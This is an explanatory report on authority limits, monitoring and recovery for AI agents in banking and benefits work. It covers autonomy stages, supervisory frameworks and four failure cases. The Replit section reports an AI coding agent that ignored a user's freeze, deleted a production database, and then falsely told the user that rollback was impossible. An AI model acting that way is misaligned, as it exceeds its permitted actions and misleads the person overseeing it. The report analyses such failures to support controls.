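# Authority limits, monitoring and recovery before AI systems are given more autonomy in regulated work

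## AI systems that act in regulated workflows

Banks, insurers and public agencies have long used statistical models to score loan applicants, flag suspicious payments and sort claims. Often the model produced a number and an employee decided what to do with it. Newer systems also carry out the decision. An AI system that acts through software tools, for instance by paying a claim or sending a letter, is called an agent. Much of the work that institutions now give agents is in regulated workflows, which are sequences of decisions in credit, payments, claims or benefits that are subject to duties set by law or a supervisory authority.

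*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) describes financial agents that interpret a goal, split it into tasks, call outside tools and data, track their progress and revise the plan as they go. One agent might retrieve an applicant's file, price the risk and issue credit terms. Another might examine a money-laundering alert and either close it or pass it to an investigator. Han lists JPMorgan Chase, Visa and Mastercard among the firms already deploying systems of several cooperating agents.

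An institution's duties stay the same when software takes over the work. A lender that declines a loan must give its reasons whether an underwriter or an AI agent made the decision. Before an institution lets an agent do more, it therefore needs a person who is accountable for the errors that remain after testing, and limits that the surrounding software enforces. It also needs monitoring, a procedure that staff have tested for stopping the agent and repairing its errors, and a rule for when the agent may gain authority and when it must lose some.

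### From advising to acting

Han distinguishes four stages of autonomy: assist, recommend, act with approval, and act autonomously. A hypothetical loan application shows how they differ. The applicant's employer pays her every two weeks, but the system mistakes one payslip for a full month's income and understates her income by more than half.

At the assist stage, the system retrieves the applicant's credit data and writes a summary for a loan officer. One figure in the summary, the applicant's income, is wrong. If the officer checks the payslip, she corrects the figure and nobody outside the bank learns of it. But she may trust the summary and turn the applicant down. The error does damage only if the officer also fails to catch it.

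At the recommend stage, the system adds a conclusion, such as "deny, income too low." The officer still makes the decision and enters it herself, but her task has changed a little because she can now agree with the system's conclusion, and disagreeing means going back to the documents.

When the system has authority to act on approval, it prepares the denial, the letter and the entry in the bank's records. Once the officer approves, it issues the denial, sends the letter and updates the records. She now only has to click once, and the letter can leave the bank seconds later.

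When the system acts alone, it denies the loan and sends the letter. The applicant may be the first person to compare the payslip with the income figure, but only if she reads the stated reason and recognises it as wrong. If she then goes to another lender instead of objecting, the bank receives no complaint that could alert it to the error.

The model and its mistake are identical in all four versions. The number of people between the mistake and its effect has fallen to zero, and the bank's work afterwards has grown from correcting a paragraph to reopening a decision that a customer has already received. Han concentrates on a further difference, the evidence that the bank must keep. If the agent only summarises the file, a human reviewer can account for the decision. If the agent may deny the loan, the bank must be able to show an examiner months later how the agent reached that result.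 He defines a "verifiability gap" for each decision:

G = max(0, R(A) − V)

Here A is the authority that the institution has delegated, R(A) is the verification required for that authority, and V is what the institution can still verify from the records it kept. R rises with each stage, but V depends on record-keeping and does not rise automatically, so a bank can open a gap by promoting a system without changing anything else about it. The definition has no natural unit for R or V, so it is more useful for comparing two arrangements than for measuring one. Han's credit experiment, which used data from the credit-scoring company FICO, illustrates the gap. A routine model refresh moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the policy threshold, and an auditor who held only the refreshed model could not reproduce the original denial.

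The best-known official figures on how many institutions have reached the last stage date from 2024. In a Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey published that November, 75% of responding UK firms already used AI. Firms reported some automated decision-making in 55% of their use cases and full autonomy in only 2%. The 55% and 2% figures are shares of use cases, so they are a poor guide to the number of firms or decisions. One autonomous fraud filter can make millions of decisions a month, while a drafting tool makes none. The survey also predates the recent spread of agents, so its 2% figure is a historical baseline, not an estimate for late 2026. Banks have since moved from virtual assistants to regulatory monitoring and credit underwriting, according to a June 2026 Reuters report published by CNA, *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.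 The report doesn't give the number of systems that decide without a person.

### An agent for disputed card payments

The running example is also invented. A US bank uses an agent to handle claims from customers who dispute a debit-card transaction, typically saying that they did not make it or that the amount is wrong. The agent reads the claim, the account history, the transaction record and anything the merchant has sent. It can credit the customer, deny the claim by letter, or escalate the case to an employee. It decides 20,000 claims a month, about 28 an hour round the clock. The average claim is $120, so roughly $2.4 million a month depends on its decisions. When expert reviewers re-examine those decisions, they find 3% of them wrong, which comes to 600 a month, or about 20 a day.

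Regulation E, the federal rule that implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, sets the bank's duties to these customers. After a customer gives timely notice of an error, the bank must investigate promptly and reach a decision within 10 business days, or longer for new accounts. It may take up to 45 days if it provisionally credits the account by that deadline, and up to 90 days for certain disputes, including point-of-sale debit-card purchases. The bank must correct an error within one business day of finding it and report the outcome within three business days of finishing the investigation. If it finds no error, it must explain its findings in writing and tell the customer that they may request the documents it relied on. If it takes back a provisional credit, it must notify the customer of the date and amount, and for five business days it must honour certain payments that the credit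 would have covered, without an overdraft charge. In a lawsuit over an unauthorised transfer, the Act requires the bank to prove that the customer authorised it.

An agent's speed is useful here because there are many claims and the deadlines are short. But the denial letter is a legal act with required contents, and a bank that cannot reconstruct why the agent denied a claim will have difficulty meeting its burden of proof.

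The table below sets the dispute agent beside the credit agent at each stage. The credit column follows Han.

| Stage | Credit application | Disputed card payment | Effect of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assist | Retrieves credit data | Summarises the file | None outside the bank unless an employee relies on it |
| Recommend | Recommends terms | Recommends payment or denial | None outside the bank unless an employee adopts it |
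| Act with approval | Issues terms after approval | Credits or denies after approval | Reaches the customer once an employee consents |
| Act alone | Approves, denies or prices | Credits or denies | Reaches the customer before any employee sees the case |

A stage of autonomy applies to an action more than to a whole system. The bank could let the agent pay small claims alone, require approval for every denial, and limit it to making a recommendation when a customer reports a stolen card. The agent then has three levels of autonomy, and a bank that reports only one of them to its board or examiners is probably reporting the one that raises the least concern.

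### Performance, authority and recovery

Performance is how often the agent is right, in this case 97% of the time. Authority is what the bank permits it to do. Recovery is what the bank can undo, and how fast. Institutions tend to measure performance most carefully, because developers routinely produce accuracy figures when they build a system. A good accuracy figure is not enough to justify confidence in the whole arrangement, because it doesn't measure authority or recovery.

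Suppose the bank installs a new version of the agent that halves the error rate to 1.5%, reducing wrong decisions from 600 a month to 300. This improvement is worth having at any stage of autonomy, but it doesn't change the agent's permissions. If the old version could credit any amount to any account, the new one can too, and a fraudster who finds a way to trigger such a credit profits as much as before.

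Recovery has not improved either. Imagine that a faulty update causes the agent to decide one claim in four wrongly, and that three days pass before employees notice and stop it. In that time it decides about 2,000 claims, 500 of them wrongly. The number of wrong decisions during such a fault is

wrong decisions = r × T × f

where r is the rate at which the agent decides claims, T is the time until it stops, and f is the share of decisions that the fault spoils. The normal error rate appears nowhere in the product. A bank that had spent its budget on cutting T from three days to three hours would have faced about 21 wrong decisions from the same fault, with the old 3% agent still in place.

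How much the bank can undo also depends on which action went wrong. An unnecessary escalation takes an employee a few minutes. A mistaken credit is harder to reverse because the customer may have spent the money, and taking back a provisional credit triggers Regulation E's notice and payment duties. Wrongful denials are the worst of the three for the customer. The bank can pay the $120 later, but it cannot undo a missed rent payment or the weeks without the money. Customers who believed the denial letter will not call again, so the bank has to find them. Two agents with the same 3% error rate can therefore create very different amounts of repair work, depending on whether they err towards paying or refusing.

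Good performance by an agent reduces how often a bank needs its authority limits and repair procedures, but it doesn't show that they will work when needed. Fewer errors mean fewer repairs, and a more capable agent may detect a suspicious instruction that a weaker one would follow. Performance is also the most natural evidence for granting more authority, since an agent that is often wrong shouldn't be given more. But good performance can also make recovery harder, because it gives the bank a reason to shrink the team that used to decide claims by hand, and that team would have to take over when the agent stops.

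US bank supervisors have begun to draw a similar distinction. *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin published on 4 November 2026 by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, introduced a framework for examiners who evaluate banks' use of AI. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying risk by potential consequences, transfer of agency and degree of human oversight rather than by technical sophistication. It gives the example of a simple rules-based agent with permission to initiate transactions, which could present more risk than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. The OCC also covers permitted actions under "purpose" and the ability to detect, contain, recover from and remediate failures under "resilience", so a bank can do well on the first and badly on the second.

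The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* singles out systems that remain operational while taking inappropriate actions. This hazard, one of several on the OCC's list, deserves particular attention in work like the dispute agent's. Traditional continuity plans deal with outages, which are easy to notice. If an agent were denying valid claims, a dashboard of uptime and processing speed would show no problem.

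### Where supervisors stand

The OCC's November framework covers some of what the US agencies left out of their guidance in the spring. On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, which bankers know by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The new guidance is SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. It excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", along with deterministic rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

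Together, the two exclusions leave out both the dispute agent and the simple rules-based agent that the OCC would use as a warning in November. This is because model risk guidance deals chiefly with whether an estimate is sound and whether the bank uses it properly, so it covers performance much more readily than the power to move money. Even within that scope, the agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objected that the agencies had left bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves.

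In the same bulletin, the agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future." In June CNA still described the request as planned, and it appears not to have come out by late November. A separate, narrower request from the FDIC alone concerns examinations of banks' information technology and mentions agentic AI among several emerging technologies, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. In it, the FDIC asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from properly controlled experimentation.

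The OCC's framework, by contrast, is aimed at generative and agentic systems. Following an executive order of autumn 2026, the OCC uses "Super Intelligence" for the technologies that federal law had called artificial intelligence, so the term covers even an ordinary customer-service chatbot. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) summarises the framework's four illustrative risk tiers. Tier 4, the lowest, covers uses that people control and that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1 covers systems that have significant autonomy and can affect customers or finances. The invented dispute agent would seem to belong in Tier 1 once it acts alone, even though its average claim is only $120.

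Two of the OCC's terms match two of the four stages. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that "human-in-the-loop" means a person reviews and approves an action before the system executes it. This matches the stage of acting with approval. "Human-on-the-loop" means a person actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene, which matches the stage of acting alone under supervision. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

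The framework creates no enforceable standard. The National Law Review notes that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves, but still advises banks to pay close attention to it. The advice is sensible, because examiners are already asking banks these questions. In June, CNA cited people familiar with routine examinations who said supervisors were asking about "kill switches" and contingency plans. By October the questions were more specific, according to another Reuters report, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were asking what limits banks place on agents, how banks monitor and approve agents' actions, whether banks can audit agents' decisions, and how banks would shut agents down. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, who also said the agencies were gathering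 information and not yet prescribing anything.

The OCC is one of several US bank supervisors. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published its own material for examining AI. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the material contains questions, document requests and risk tiers.

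Singapore has gone further towards a single set of expectations. On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued guidelines on AI risk management. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the expectations on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027. Those on controls over an AI system's life cycle, and on the capabilities an institution needs, apply from 7 October 2028.

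In its November 2025 consultation, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management*, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed that financial institutions rate each use of AI by impact, complexity and reliance. Under the final guidelines, institutions are to consider the consequences of poor performance and how much autonomy they give the system, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. Proofreading e-mails needs only basic policies, while credit decisions and insurance underwriting need stricter scrutiny. An institution's inventory of its AI systems should record the people accountable for them. The institution remains accountable for AI that a vendor built or runs. If it cannot bring the risk of a vendor's service within the level it has chosen to accept, MAS expects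 it to consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service.

Under the phased timetable, an institution in Singapore could put an agent into production in 2027 with its inventory and risk ratings in place, a year before MAS expects it to meet the guidelines' full standards for testing and monitoring. MAS plans to consult the industry during 2027 on what further guidance agentic AI needs. Until that guidance exists, firms that want to stop requiring approval for an agent's actions will have to decide for themselves what evidence is enough.

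## Failures in which authority or recovery fell behind performance

Past failures of automated systems can help a firm decide what evidence it needs before it stops approving an agent's actions. Four are publicly documented: Knight Capital's share-trading software in 2012, Citigroup's mistaken share sale in London in 2022, Australia's Robodebt scheme, and a coding agent that deleted a customer's database in 2025. The same questions apply to each: who answered for the error, what limited the system, how people found the fault, how long they took to stop it, and what the repair cost. The delay consists of detection time, from the first wrong action to its discovery, and stopping time, from discovery to the last wrong action.

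The Knight, Citigroup and Robodebt failures all involved conventional, rule-based automation. They are still relevant to AI agents because any systems that can place orders or raise debts need limits and a way to correct the harm they cause. Well-documented failures of AI agents at regulated firms are scarce. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) argues that financial firms are governing agents badly, but its three real cases are a trading strategy, an investment fund run by human discretion and an airline's chatbot. No 2026 failure of an agent at a bank, insurer or benefits agency appears to have as full a public record as the older cases.

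All four cases became known through failures, so they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. Knight's software handled roughly 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, and the days it worked produced no enforcement file. Calculating a rate would require counting those days, along with similar systems at other firms that never caused an incident.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital Americas was a US broker. Its order router, SMARS, took a customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. Knight had written new code for a retail order programme that the New York Stock Exchange was due to open on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, reconstructed what followed, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

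According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a technician installing the new code on eight servers missed one. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The missed server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, programmers moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and they did not retest the function afterwards. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.

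Seven servers therefore handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, each flagged order activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer received a signal to stop. The router turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders in about 45 minutes. These produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million.

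Knight had limits, but none could stop the router. The unwanted positions began to accumulate in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any control that blocked orders. A cap on order prices did not apply to orders received before the market opened, which included these 212. Another part of Knight's systems detected that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, since one of its trading groups had software that shut down certain strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

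From about 8:01 a.m., well before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 e-mails to a group of Knight employees, naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. When trading began, senior employees saw large positions building up on the firm's risk monitor. But the monitor didn't display the limits, so a viewer had to know them already, and its reports became late and inaccurate when volumes were high. Detection time was still short, at least for the symptom. Most of the 45 minutes was stopping time, because staff could see the positions but didn't know what was causing them.

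Knight had no procedure to tell its technology staff when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, and they looked for the cause while the router went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This rollback, or return to an earlier version of a system or its data, made things worse. The earlier version contained Power Peg, and incoming orders now carried the reused flag, which activated the defective function on those servers too. Rolling back is a natural response to a bad software update, but it helps only if the earlier version is safe under present conditions.

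The SEC's rule on brokers' access to markets required Knight's chief executive to certify each year that the firm's controls complied with it. The chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, but because of a drafting mistake it stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply. More seriously, the staff who carried out the reviews behind the certificate had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

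Knight had an earlier incident in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly kept using data from a weekend disaster-recovery test to quote prices the following Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The incident gave Knight reason to examine whether other systems could also send erroneous orders, but it only fixed the system involved and added an item to a checklist.

Knight could not undo the damage by deleting its orders, because every completed trade involved another party. It took the loss, ran into problems with its regulatory capital, and combined with a rival trading firm, GETCO, the following July. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, a small penalty by comparison, in its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

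### Citigroup in London, May 2022

Unlike Knight, which had almost no controls between its router and the market, Citigroup had many, and some of them worked. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion.

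The trader did check the order's value. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) explains why the check failed. The field the trader consulted should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price. A data feed was down, so the software used a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected apart from the minus sign. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

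At 08:56 a pop-up showed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisory arm, counts 65 of them as hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft blocks with one click, and overrode them without reading the whole list. One of the overridden warnings should have given the value of the whole order, but it showed that the value could not be found because market data was missing. A final confirmation box then showed about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

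The table follows the order from entry to cancellation, using the FCA's figures, which do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| What happened | Number of stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| Execution system did not accept orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended orders during execution | 242 | $163 billion |
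| Orders remained free to trade until cancellation | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. This was about 24 times the intended amount, but only 0.3% of what the trader had entered. Part of the reduction came from the hard blocks on any single stock order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, which removed more than half of the basket's value. The execution system also did not accept seven orders, but this was more a matter of luck, because data was missing and markets were closed for the holiday. Much of the remaining protection came from the trading algorithm, which was designed to spread the sale across the day and had completed only a small part of it in 14 minutes. Even so, an index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes.

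A limit on the total value of a basket would have stopped the entire order. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had such a limit since 2013, but the firm had never extended it to London. By the time of the incident, the New York limit was $4 billion. The London desk had only a soft warning at $100 million. Another control suspended trading in a stock whose price had moved too far since the order began. Staff had loosened its threshold from 5% to 15% during the March 2020 market turmoil, and nobody reviewed the change for more than two years. On the day of the incident, this control suspended only eight orders.

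Two teams should have noticed the sale as it happened. One usually monitored orders from outside clients but was covering for the desk that watched internal orders, which was on scheduled leave and had handed over at 08:48, eight minutes before the pop-up appeared. The covering team did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders, and it spent part of the next 15 minutes phoning colleagues and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling. The other team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team sent an email at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the cancellation, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

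The trader found the mistake at 09:07, after noticing an unexpected position on a risk screen, and cancelled the order at 09:10:30 after several attempts. Finding the mistake took about ten minutes, and cancelling the order took about another three and a half. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade, and its two UK regulators fined it about £61.6 million in total.

The regulators fined the firm but named no individual in their notices as accountable for the missing limit. The weakness was already known. In August and October 2020, Citigroup's internal audit and compliance staff reported that managers of a related share-trading business were not monitoring traders' overrides of soft blocks. A supervisory letter in August 2020 had also stressed the importance of automated blocks on large trades. In May 2021, a software error sent more than a million orders for a single stock after an attempt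 to switch off a duplicate check had also disabled the control against repeated orders.

Within 11 days of the 2022 incident, Citigroup had changed the London desk's limits to block baskets worth more than $4 billion in total, cut the limit on individual stock orders from $2 billion to $250 million, and restored the 5% price threshold. The new basket limit would have stopped the $444 billion order, but it would still let through a basket more than 60 times as large as the one the trader intended. It therefore protects less well against smaller mistakes that could still be expensive.

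### Robodebt, 2015 to 2019

Robodebt ran for more than four years, whereas both trading failures were over within an hour. Australia's Department of Human Services developed the scheme to recover supposed overpayments of social security benefits. The scheme compared the income people reported with annual figures from the tax office and relied heavily on "income averaging", which spread a person's earnings evenly over the period in question.

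Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and correctly claims benefits for the other half. Her annual income of A$26,000, averaged over 26 fortnights, is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have earned money in every fortnight for which she reported none. The arithmetic is correct, but it produces a debt she does not owe. An expert who examined income averaging for the later public inquiry wrote in The Conversation that it assumed stable earnings throughout the year, which many people without standard full-time jobs do not have.

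In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that income averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. Robodebt fits this section imperfectly because its performance was poor too. Even so, officials could have tested the software thoroughly against its specification and found nothing wrong. The department had given an automated process the power to assert debts without establishing that the law allowed it to calculate them this way. The law should have limited what the scheme could do, but nothing in the process enforced that limit.

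Warnings about Robodebt came early. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's prudential regulator, records that the scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how tribunal members repeatedly struck down the use of averaging and oversight agencies held several inquiries while the scheme continued. A tribunal win could cancel one person's debt without changing the method that had produced it. The royal commission heard evidence that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality (The New Daily, 2023).

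If we count the end of 2016 as the point of discovery, detecting the problem took about a year and a half and stopping it took almost three more years. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging, and the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year. Officials and ministers had the power to stop issuing the debts earlier, and no technical obstacle prevented them, but they did not do so.

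The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) suggest where responsibility had been lost. The commission called for a system to bring significant tribunal decisions to the attention of senior officials, and for better ways for frontline staff to report problems. It recommended that the Department of Social Services either finalise draft legal advice within three months or document a decision not to. It also recommended that the law make clear that the public service commissioner could inquire into the conduct of former agency heads. This matters because a scheme can take years to unravel, and an accountable owner is a weak safeguard if they can avoid the consequences by leaving the post.

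Repairing the harm from Robodebt has already taken longer than the scheme lasted. The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It wrongly collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, The New Daily reported in 2023. After a settlement in 2021, the government distributed about A$112 million in compensation in 2022, on top of refunding and cancelling debts. More than half of the recipients got less than A$300, and a quarter got less than A$50, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*.

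The first settlement was reached without information that the inquiry later uncovered, SBS reported, and the claimants' lawyers appealed in September 2024. The Federal Court approved a second settlement on 23 June 2026. The government will pay another A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million to administer the payments, according to *New robodebt class action settlement* by Services Australia, the agency that now delivers the benefits. The lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment will start to receive money in mid-2028, about 13 years after the scheme began.

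The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) put the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Money magazine described the scheme as part of a package meant to save A$1.5 billion over five years. Neither figure measures the harm to the people who received the debts, and a refund cannot reverse that harm. Some went without food, and the inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

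### The Replit database deletion, July 2025

The fourth case does involve an AI agent, although not in regulated work. Replit sells a service in which an agent writes and runs software from a customer's written requests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software-industry community SaaStr, was using it to build an application and posting about his progress on X. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. The agent nevertheless ran a command that erased the production database, which held the application's live data. Lemkin wrote that the database had contained records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

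The freeze was an instruction in the agent's conversation with its user. The agent still had access to the database, so the data was safe only as long as the agent followed the instruction. Unlike an employee who knowingly ignores an order, an agent may lose track of an instruction or give it too little weight, and the database will still accept a command that violates the freeze.

The agent that had caused the damage also generated a message incorrectly telling Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it restored the data. A customer who believed the message might have started rebuilding the records by hand.

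Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable. He said Replit was introducing an automatic separation between development and production databases, so that an agent working on unfinished software could not reach live data. He also pointed to the company's backups and promised a mode in which customers could plan with the agent without it changing anything. The separation is the most important of these measures because it works even when an agent disregards its instructions. The evidence for this case is thinner than for the others because it comes mainly from posts by the customer and the supplier. The case shows that such a deletion is possible, but it can't be used to estimate how often agents ignore a freeze.

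### Shared weaknesses and differences

The cases differ most in how long it took people to act once they had noticed that something was wrong.

| Case | Who noticed | Stopping time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Senior staff watching positions | Most of 45 minutes | More than $460 million in losses |
| Citigroup | The trader who made the mistake | About 3.5 minutes | $48 million loss and £61.6 million in fines |
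| Robodebt | Benefit recipients, their advocates and tribunals | Almost three years | More than A$2.4 billion |
| Replit | The customer | Not applicable: one command did the damage | Data restored; other costs unclear |

In every case, someone had already stated the relevant limit, but the system could still act despite it. Knight's account had a $2 million limit, Citigroup's trader received soft warnings, Robodebt was subject to social security law, and Lemkin had declared a freeze. Citigroup is a partial exception because its hard blocks canceled $248 billion of orders. The same pop-up contained both hard-block and soft warnings, and the trader overrode all the soft ones.

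Knight, Citigroup and the Australian government also had information that could have prevented or shortened their failures. More alerts would probably not have helped. Knight's staff received 97 e-mails and Citigroup's trader 711 warnings, but neither firm had made a particular person responsible for reading them and stopping the system. The Australian officials who ignored advice had a different problem. They could have understood the warning and still had reasons to carry on, and better monitoring does little when an institution does not want to know what is wrong.

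Rollback recovered Lemkin's data but increased Knight's losses. It would have helped little with Robodebt, because restoring an older version of the software would not have returned anyone's money. Knight and Citigroup bore most of the direct cost of their own mistakes, so they had a strong reason to stop quickly once they understood what was happening. Robodebt's errors initially brought money in, and the people who paid had little power to halt the scheme.

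In this respect, the invented bank's dispute agent resembles Robodebt more than Knight. At 28 claims an hour, it would decide only 21 claims in 45 minutes, worth about $2,500 in total. But if it misread one bank rule and wrongly denied 5% of claims for 52 months, as long as Robodebt lasted, the wrong denials would total 52,000 claims worth about $6.2 million. The bank would keep that money until somebody noticed, and no sudden trading loss would alert anyone to the error.

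## Measuring the errors that remain and naming their owner

The invented bank's dispute agent decides 97% of claims correctly. That figure is of little use to a manager who has to approve the agent, because it doesn't show what goes wrong in the other 3% or who pays for it. The agent's residual error is the wrong decisions that get past testing and every other control. The bank should describe this error precisely enough for one person to accept or refuse it before the agent decides claims alone.

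### What the 3% contains

Assume that 400 of the agent's 600 wrong decisions a month are wrong payments, which credit a customer who was owed nothing, and 200 are wrong denials, which refuse a valid claim. At $120 each, the wrong payments cost the bank $48,000 a month, unless it can recover the money from merchants, and the wrong denials cost customers $24,000.

The bank will probably discover wrong payments sooner. They reduce its own funds, and a merchant may object to them, so assume an average of one month. A wrong denial comes to light only if the customer persists or a reviewer happens to reopen the file, so assume six months. The number of undiscovered errors at any time is then

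undiscovered errors = errors per month × months to discovery

This gives 400 undiscovered wrong payments, worth $48,000, and 1,200 undiscovered wrong denials, worth $144,000, even though the agent makes half as many wrong denials as wrong payments.

The 3% may also leave out some errors. If reviewers check only whether the agent should have paid, they will count a late decision as correct and pass a justified denial whose letter fails to explain the bank's findings. Both can breach Regulation E.

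| Error | Number a month | Direct cost | Who bears it | Likely time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payment | 400 | $48,000 | Bank | One month |
| Wrong denial | 200 | $24,000 | Customer | Six months, sometimes never |
| Late decision | Outside the 3% | Varies with the delay | Customer | Same day, if the bank tracks deadlines |
| Justified denial, inadequate letter | Outside the 3% | None at first | Customer, who cannot tell whether to object | Whenever an employee rereads the letter |
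| Unnecessary escalation | Outside the 3% | A few minutes of work | Bank | Same day |

A single error rate also doesn't show how reliable each kind of decision is. If the agent pays 16,000 claims and denies 4,000, and 2.5% of the payments and 5% of the denials are wrong, its overall error rate is 3%, but one in 20 denied customers has been wrongly denied.

These numbers are estimates because reviewers cannot re-examine every decision. Suppose they draw 1,000 decisions at random and find 30 errors, 10 of them wrong denials. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true number of wrong denials could be anywhere from about 110 to 370 a month. The bank could get a more precise estimate by drawing its 1,000 cases from the denials alone. If 50 of those were wrong, the range would narrow to roughly 150 to 260, for about the same work.

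The bank can now put a specific proposal to a manager. Each month, the agent will refuse to pay about 200 customers money the bank owes them, $120 on average. They will wait about six months for it, if they get it at all. The agent will also pay about 400 claims that it should have refused.

### Why the cheaper errors may matter more

If only direct cost mattered, the bank should work on wrong payments first, but doing so can shift losses to its customers. Suppose its developers make the agent stricter, so that wrong payments fall from 400 to 300 and wrong denials rise from 200 to 300. The agent is still 97% accurate, and its errors still add up to $72,000, but the bank is $24,000 a month better off. It saves $12,000 in wrong payments and keeps another $12,000 that belongs to its customers. A team with a target for reducing the bank's losses would report this as a success. Robodebt's errors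 favoured the government in the same way.

The $120 is only the disputed amount. A customer may also pay overdraft fees or spend hours on the phone, and the bank may have to handle a complaint or a lawsuit. If these further costs average more than $120 for each wrong denial, the 200 wrong denials cost more in total than the 400 wrong payments.

A wrong denial can also break the law or a promise. Wells Fargo, for example, promises not to hold customers responsible for unauthorised card transactions that they report promptly, so denying a claim that meets those terms would break that promise.

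Wrong payments can multiply, because a fraudster who discovers what kind of claim the agent always pays can submit it again under other names. Nobody has a similar reason to seek out wrong denials. The bank therefore needs a separate maximum for each type of error. With only a combined maximum, it could offset a rise in wrong denials with a fall in wrong payments.

### What the accountable owner must hold

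The accountable owner is the named person who accepts the residual error, answers for it and can restrict or stop the system. For the dispute agent, the head of card disputes is a natural choice. She hears the complaints, and her employees would have to decide the claims if the agent stopped.

She needs current error data, broken down by type, from people who don't report to her. Last year's test results may no longer apply, because the agent and the typical claims it handles may have changed since. She also needs the authority to restrict or stop the agent without asking permission, because if she has to persuade a committee first, she can only recommend stopping it.

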